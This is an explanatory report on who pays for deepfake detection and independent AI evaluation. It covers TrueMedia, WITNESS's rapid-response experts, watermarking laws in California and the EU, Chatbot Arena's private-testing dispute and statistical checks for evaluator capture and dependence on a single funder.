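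TrueMedia's *How It Works* describes a closed trial with a waiting list. The free public service has now been unavailable for longer than it ran. In the trial, several detectors check each image or audio clip, and the project's forensics staff then verify the result. A separate function assesses whether written claims are true. The page doesn't list video, which the original service covered. TrueMedia thanks Camp.org for its continuing support and asks for donations and technical help, so the move has given the project professors and students but not yet a visibly broader set of funders.

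### Experts on call

Universities have run other free services. In 2024 Northwestern University opened one to a limited number of verified journalists, according to its *Deepfake-Detection System Is Now Live* (2024). According to University at Buffalo's *DeepFake O'Meter*, so many people asked the researcher Siwei Lyu to check recordings that his laboratory there built a public website to help them. According to the site, its detectors are research prototypes and may give inconsistent results. Universities can supply skilled students cheaply, but their researchers advance by publishing new methods, and few will build careers on answering late-night requests from newsrooms.

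A journalist, fact-checker or civil society group sends a suspicious recording to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. WITNESS passes it to outside forensics teams, which run their own tools and examine the results. Some teams decline recordings of very poor quality. WITNESS then explains the findings and their limits in plain language, and the fact-checker weighs them alongside other evidence, such as satellite images or witness accounts.

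Human review has caught detectors' errors. Before Ghana's last general election, the experts found that a detector had wrongly flagged an audio recording of the president. In a Mexican case, journalists ran an original photograph and a manipulated version through several public detectors. The tools contradicted each other, and one flagged the original, but the Force's experts reached a conclusive result.

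Even so, 36% of the Force's cases failed to produce a reliable result, according to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*. Poor recordings and unrepresentative training data were among the reasons. For example, the experts couldn't determine the origin of a walkie-talkie conversation from Sudan's civil war because radio speech sounds so different from the recordings their tools were trained on. In another case, loud music hid the evidence in a clip said to feature Georgia's president.

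The 36% is not an error rate, because an expert who says "we can't tell" has given a newsroom a good reason not to publish. A funder should pay for each case examined or for the experts' time, because paying only for definite verdicts would reward guessing.

WITNESS coordinates the Force, but neither its announcement nor *TRIED* identifies who funds it or who pays for the experts' hours. An outsider can't tell how long the Force would last if WITNESS lost a grant or the experts became too busy. The Force's capacity also looks small. WITNESS's report draws on more than 40 cases, and the paper covers those from March 2023 to April 2025. If 40 was close to the total, the Force handled fewer than two a month.

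### What TRIED asks of a detector

*TRIED* stands for "Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection". WITNESS calls it a benchmark, but it is a checklist for people who build, buy or regulate detectors, not a scored test like FrontierMath. It has six parts:

- **Real conditions.** The detector should cope with compressed files, background noise and several people talking at once.
- **Explanation.** It should state its limits and point to the suspicious part of a recording, because fact-checkers struggle to interpret a bare confidence score.
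- **Access.** Its intended users should be able to afford it and use it without programming skills or a fast connection.
- **Fairness.** Its makers should train and test it on varied faces, languages and accents.
- **Durability.** They should update it, tell users about the changes, and plan its retirement before they release it.
- **Use with other evidence.** It should support an investigation and not pose as the final answer.

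Most of these items cost money and do little to raise a detector's headline accuracy. A vendor selling to American banks can do well with a detector that fails in Kiswahili. anlen and Wojciak also describe a trend of free or cheap tools becoming more expensive after attracting many users, which hurts newsrooms that rely on them. A foundation paying for free access could ask for a price guarantee that outlasts its grant.

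The durability rules could also prevent harm from detectors that stay online after their funding ends, which may keep giving confident answers about generators they have never encountered. *TRIED* recommends taking such tools offline, as TrueMedia did when it shut down its service.

### Defence money and commercial money

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded much of the early research. Its Media Forensics programme, MediFor, started in 2016 and funded ways of finding physical and digital inconsistencies in images and video, such as shadows that fall in the wrong direction. Semantic Forensics, or SemaFor, followed from 2020 to 2024. It funded research on detecting errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings, and on identifying where a fake came from and whether its maker meant harm.

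DARPA pays for research and expects others to run the results. As its SemaFor programme ended, the agency published a catalogue of open-source tools and started a public research challenge. It then arranged for the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, to continue some of the work. Commercial firms also benefited from DARPA's research funding. Hany Farid, whose research on fakes of world leaders the agency helped to fund, later co-founded GetReal, which sells detection to businesses and governments. Although the public paid for some of the basic science, a small newsroom that wants a maintained product usually still has to buy one.

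An estimated 40 detection start-ups existed by June 2024, according to Marketplace's *Deepfake detectors promise to tell truth from AI-generated fiction. Do they work?* (2024). Governments are among their customers. In late 2024, the US Defense Department gave Hive a two-year, $2.4 million contract to detect fake video, images and audio. The department was buying protection for itself, and the whole contract was worth slightly less than TrueMedia spent in one year.

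Vendors can afford to update their tools for as long as customers keep paying. They are also fairly free to call a recording fake, because the forger isn't their customer. They are much less free to publish their own error rates, because that would help rivals and forgers. anlen and Wojciak accept that full disclosure of training data and methods could help people evade a detector, and recommend that makers publish the general design and limits. That is reasonable, but it makes outside testing more important, since buyers can't inspect the product themselves.

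### Industry pools for provenance and open tools

Some companies pay to record where a file came from, which can be easier than working it out later. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021. Its standard lets a camera or an editing program attach a signed record of how a file was made and changed. Software can then detect any later change that lacks a valid signature.

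Signed records from cameras help show that a recording is genuine, which detectors do badly. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a genuine video of his own speech as a deepfake. The Force's experts concluded that the video was authentic but struggled to demonstrate this, because showing that nobody manipulated a recording is harder than finding a manipulation. A signed record from the camera would have been much better evidence.

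But social media sites often strip or rewrite the records when users upload files, and most old recordings never had any. C2PA's members pay to develop the standard, but C2PA doesn't examine unsigned recordings for a radio station two days before an election. Some of its members also make generators, and membership gives them a say in what the records contain.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) builds and maintains free safety software for online platforms, and began with child protection. It pools money from foundations and technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, and launched in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years. That money could keep shared software better maintained than TrueMedia's code, but a newsroom would still need someone to run it and interpret the results.

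### Laws that make AI companies supply detectors

California and the EU now make companies that offer AI generators pay part of the cost of identifying those generators' output. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and lawmakers have since rewritten it through SB 1000. The new version took effect on 30 September and covers every publicly accessible generator, not just those with more than a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The new version also lets companies send users to a third party's tool, which could bring detection bodies some income.

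The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. New systems have had to comply since 2 August. Older ones had until 2 December, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The maximum fine is the same as for refusing the AI Office access to a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary guide to complying.

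| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Content that companies must mark | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text |
| Source of the duty to offer a detector | The law itself | A commitment by companies that sign the code |
| Whose content the detector must cover | The company's own | The company's own |
| Price to users | Free | Free, though some small providers may charge |

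The EU exception applies to providers that have fewer than a million monthly users and whose detectors are costly to run, according to the law firm Freshfields. The code also aims to let people check content without trying each provider's detector in turn. California requires that other software be able to call the tools directly, so a public service could query dozens at once. Without such a service, many people will never use the detectors. Ball (2026) argues in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from a mark that only a machine can read.

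California will impose more duties on large online platforms in January 2027 and on makers of cameras and other recording devices in January 2028, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

### What a generator's maker can show

A company's detector can find a mark that its own system left in a recording. If it finds one, the recording almost certainly came from that system, unless someone forged the mark. If it finds nothing, the recording may be genuine, may come from another company's system, or may have lost its mark. The California committee's analysis quotes the law's author acknowledging that some marks don't yet survive file compression, added noise or deliberate attacks.

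In the same example of 1,000 recordings, 50 are fake. If 60% of the fakes came from systems that mark their output, and 70% of those marks survived, the companies' detectors would find 21 fakes. The other 29 would be among the 979 recordings with no mark. A clean result would therefore lower the chance that a recording was fake from 5% to about 3%, compared with 0.6% for the ordinary detector in the earlier example.

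The companies' tools produce very few false alarms, so they are a good first check. They are weakest against a careful forger, who can choose a generator that leaves no mark. Neither set of rules makes companies pay for tools that would find such fakes. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* notes that the EU code leaves forensic detection of unmarked content optional because the technology isn't mature enough.

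A mark doesn't prove that a recording is misleading either, since a charity might use an AI voice to read an accurate script. Someone still has to check whether the statements in the recording are true, and neither law funds that work.

The companies also have mixed motives, because they want to show that their marks work, but each match links them to a fake that may have swung an election or humiliated someone. California's rules for the tool, in the text published by CalMatters (2026), require companies to collect users' feedback on how well it works, but set no minimum accuracy and require no outside test. A company could therefore offer a free detector that often misses the company's own marks, and users would have trouble finding out.

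### Who tests the detectors

TrueMedia's most durable contribution may be Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set of fakes that circulated in 2024, including recordings that TrueMedia's users submitted. Leading open-source detectors scored roughly half as high on it as on older tests. Commercial products did better but didn't match human forensic analysts. anlen and Wojciak point out that the open-source models improved greatly after further training on such material, so current examples are worth paying for.

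Governments pay for some testing too. In America, NIST ran the evaluations for MediFor and later opened them to other researchers. Its newer GenAI programme has teams that build generators compete against teams that build detectors. In February 2026 the British government announced a framework for testing detectors against threats such as fraud, sexual abuse and impersonation, with Microsoft among its partners. Microsoft has useful expertise, but it also makes generators and helped found C2PA, so someone else should choose the test material and publish the results.

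A testing body would need fresh recordings, because a vendor can train its detector on any collection that has been public for long. Labelling 2,000 recordings a quarter would cost $480,000 a year if two analysts each spent half an hour on every recording, at $60 an hour. That is less than a fifth of what TrueMedia spent in 2024, and the body could use the same recordings to test every detector. The analysts would sometimes be wrong, so the body should also make some of the fakes itself and collect some genuine recordings from the people who filmed them. It should report false alarms separately for each language and level of compression, so that a newsroom in Accra could see how a detector performs on the kinds of recordings it receives.

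## Checking for capture and for dependence on one funder

People who suspect that an evaluator has become too friendly with the companies it tests can rarely see its contracts or emails, but they can read its reports and, if it is a charity, its accounts. Both can contain warning signs, though each sign can also have an innocent cause.

### Signs that an outsider can see

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
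|---|---|---|
| The evaluator tests for fewer risks than last year | An old test became too easy, or the grant for it ended | Did it drop the tests on which its clients did badly? |
| A report is late or never appears | The evaluator is short of staff, or the developer is still fixing a dangerous flaw | Do favourable reports come out on time? |
| The summary is milder than the findings | Someone simplified it for busy readers | Are some summaries harsher than the findings? |
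| A developer doesn't renew a contract after a bad report | The contract was only ever for one test | Does the developer renew after good reports? |
| A report doesn't mention who paid for it | The evaluator didn't think to include it | Does the evaluator answer when asked? |

Any of these is more worrying if it happens mainly after bad results. Suppose an evaluator publishes good results six weeks after a test and bad results after six months. The evaluator may need longer to check serious findings, but a funder should ask for the dates of the drafts.

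An evaluator that loses a client after an unfavorable report has probably done its job. But its replacement may publish more favorable reports, and other evaluators may soften theirs to avoid losing work.

Missing funding details are so common that they are only weak evidence of a problem on their own. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems, some by developers and some by outsiders. Only three covered how the auditors were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even those mostly described the people hired for human comparison groups. An evaluator's refusal to name its funders when asked is more suspicious.

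### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medicine has much better evidence on sponsorship than AI does, because most published trials state who funded them. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

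| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The figure for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show a difference either way. The third row measures softened summaries, since the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often.

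Sponsored studies did as well as other studies on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the usual quality checks could not explain the bias.

According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the reviewers suggested that sponsors can influence how researchers frame a study's question, design and conduct the study, analyse the data, choose which results to report and present the conclusions. For example, a company might compare its drug with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the existing treatment. Even if the researchers did everything else correctly, the study could still promote the drug misleadingly. Similarly, a developer could pay for an excellent test of its chatbot's answers when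 its customers are more worried about its agents.

Companies may also choose to fund trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce some of the gap without any bias. Lisa Bero, the senior author, called the review "definitive evidence" of bias. That seems a little strong, because the review rated its evidence as moderate for favourable results and low for favourable conclusions.

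Sharing the cost with other funders may help. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%), compared with 85 of 106 that also had other funders (80%). Both percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary trials, because successful trials tend to be cited more.

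### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute of this kind in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model, and developers often cite their rankings when they launch one. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

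*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data from about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some developers tested several unreleased versions in private and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, while academic laboratories tested none.

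A developer that picks the best of its several scores benefits partly from luck. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' margins of error overlapped. It calculated that luck would add only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would fade as new votes came in. LMArena is probably right that luck matters little in the long run, but a model gets most of its publicity at launch.

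Private testing also shows a developer which version voters like best, and this advantage may not fade. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them, though their margins of error overlapped too. LMArena defended private testing as a way to help developers find their best model, which is fair if the public gets the version that won. But the Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please voters, and LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer.

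The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena favoured large developers. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy for preferred companies. LMArena answered that it had published the policy in March 2024, that any developer could take part, and that large companies submitted more versions because they built more. The critics had an interest too, since eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The paper disclosed that some authors had submitted models.

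The criticism led to some changes. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had, without notice, almost stopped appearing in contests, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now publishes a list of retired models. It also marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model, although the critics had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private versions.

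Arena has since become a large business. It started selling evaluations to model developers and other companies in September 2025, so fees from that service can't explain the practices that Singh and colleagues had criticised in April. By June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, up from $30 million in December, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

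When LMArena announced its first funding, it promised that it would always be "neutral". It now sells services to companies whose models it ranks. This does not show that its rankings favour customers. Visitors decide which model wins each contest, and LMArena publishes its ranking software and some of its data. But its staff decide how often each model appears and when to retire it. LMArena could ease concerns about its neutrality by publishing which of the developers it ranks are customers and how much of its income they provide.

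### Why a publication record rarely proves capture

Suppose an evaluator reports unfavourable findings in 40% of its unpaid evaluations but only 20% of its paid ones. This difference is weak evidence of capture unless there are many evaluations.

| Evaluations of each kind | Unfavourable when unpaid | Unfavourable when paid | Chance of a gap this large without bias | Chance of detecting a real gap of this size |
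|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 4 | About 30% | About 25% |
| 80 | 32 | 16 | About 1% | About 80% |

The last column uses the common standard that a result counts only if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. With 20 evaluations of each kind, an outsider would usually miss a real bias of this size, so finding no clear difference wouldn't show that the evaluator is unbiased. The outsider would need about 80 of each. At eight evaluations a year, the evaluator in the worked budget would take ten years to complete 80 paid ones even if it did no unpaid work, and by then nobody would be using the models it tested first.

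Very large gaps between industry-sponsored and other research can be detected with fewer studies. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* compared studies of whether these cholesterol drugs are worth their price. None of the 54 industry-sponsored studies reached a neutral or unfavourable conclusion, compared with 13 of the other 35. But among studies of patients who already had heart disease, the figures were none of 30 and 2 of 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

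Even 80 evaluations of each kind would not show why the results differed. Developers might pay for tests mainly when they expect a model to do well, while foundations might pay for tests of the models that worry them most. Combining several evaluators' records would produce a large sample sooner, but it could make one lenient evaluator harder to detect among strict ones.

### Checks that work on a single model

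A second evaluator can avoid most of these problems by repeating the test. Suppose a paid evaluator reports that a model refused 380 of 400 dangerous requests, but another evaluator sends the same requests to the same version and counts only 340 refusals. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the two evaluators can compare the answers one by one to find the cause. It might be bias, a mistake or different software settings, but the public gets a corrected result in any case.

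Two organisations rarely report results for the same model on the same test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public results for 49,865 pairings of a model with a test, and 98.2% of the pairings had results from only one party. Of 181 sets of results that came from more than one organisation, 94 differed by more than 5%. Many evaluators used different settings, so these differences don't show that half of them were biased. The paper also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answer.

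A funder should require evaluators to record their settings and keep the models' answers. It should also pick some tests at random for a second evaluator to repeat, like the back-checks in Gujarat, and make sure the developer doesn't choose that evaluator.

Keeping some test questions private, as SecureBio and Epoch AI do, helps to catch a different problem, which is a developer training its model on the test. This can happen by accident, since published questions spread across the web.

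Familiarity with a test can raise a model's score substantially. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain on Arena itself.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't guarantee a useful test. In a computer simulation of the market for AI models, Dave and colleagues found that secrecy narrowed the gap between test scores and users' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. Secrecy also makes the evaluator harder to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators that hide part of their tests. A captured evaluator could leak secret questions to a client or quietly remove the ones its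 client's model fails. To prevent this, an evaluator could deposit a copy of the questions with someone independent before testing begins and publish them once it stops using them.

A standard reporting template makes omissions easier to spot. The audit cards that Staufer and colleagues propose have six parts:

- who the auditors are
- what they tested
- how they tested it
- what access, time and other resources they had
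- who selected them, who paid them and on what terms
- who reviewed their work

Auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. Most current reports would leave large parts of the card blank. Only seven of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined described the auditors' access and resources, and none specified what changes to the model would make the findings out of date.

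An evaluator can still lie on a card, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that disclosures are hard to verify and take time to write. But a false statement is easier to challenge than a missing one. Evaluators should fill in the planned scope before testing, so readers can see whether it later shrinks. This is not yet normal practice, since none of the 635 tests in the collection by Reuel and colleagues had a link to a plan registered in advance.

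### How long the evaluator could survive without its largest funder

Anyone with an evaluator's accounts can also check how dependent it is on one funder. Suppose it spends $10 million a year, gets 70% of that from one donor and has $5 million in reserve. If the donor leaves and spending stays the same, the evaluator must take $7 million a year from its reserve, which would run out in just under nine months.

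| Situation when the donor leaves | Months until the money runs out |
|---|---|
| No change | 8.6 |
| The donor gives six months' notice and keeps paying during it | 14.6 |
| The donor gives a year's notice and keeps paying during it | 20.6 |
| The reserve is $10 million | 17.1 |
| A second funder already pays half of the donor's 70% | 17.1 |
| A second funder, a year's notice and a $10 million reserve | 46.3 |

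Nine months is a short time to find a donor willing to give $7 million a year, especially as staff may start leaving once they hear the news. The evaluator could stretch the reserve to 12 months by immediately cutting its spending by a fifth, but it would then have fewer people to do the work that might attract a new donor.

The longer notice period is the cheapest improvement, because the existing donor only has to promise it. Doubling the reserve means raising another $5 million and leaving it unspent, though it could pay for six months of testing. A second funder doesn't add to the total cost but may take years to find.

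The evaluator's position may be worse than its accounts suggest. Some of the reserve may be restricted to particular projects, and closing an office and paying off staff also costs money. If the evaluator needs $1 million for that closure, the rest of the reserve would last less than seven months instead of nine. The evaluator may also depend more heavily on one donor. If that donor provided 95% of its income, roughly Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's listed donations, the full $5 million would last just over six months.

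The same calculation applies to an evaluator funded by fees. The Next Web reports that Arena's customers pay for what they use, so a large customer could stop buying with little or no notice. Arena has raised enough from investors to survive losing one, but a small evaluator with similar contracts might have to start laying off staff within weeks.

A second funder helps only if it would stay when the first one left. A careful funder would therefore repeat the calculation, treating donors as a single funder if they share an adviser or hold their wealth in the same company's shares.
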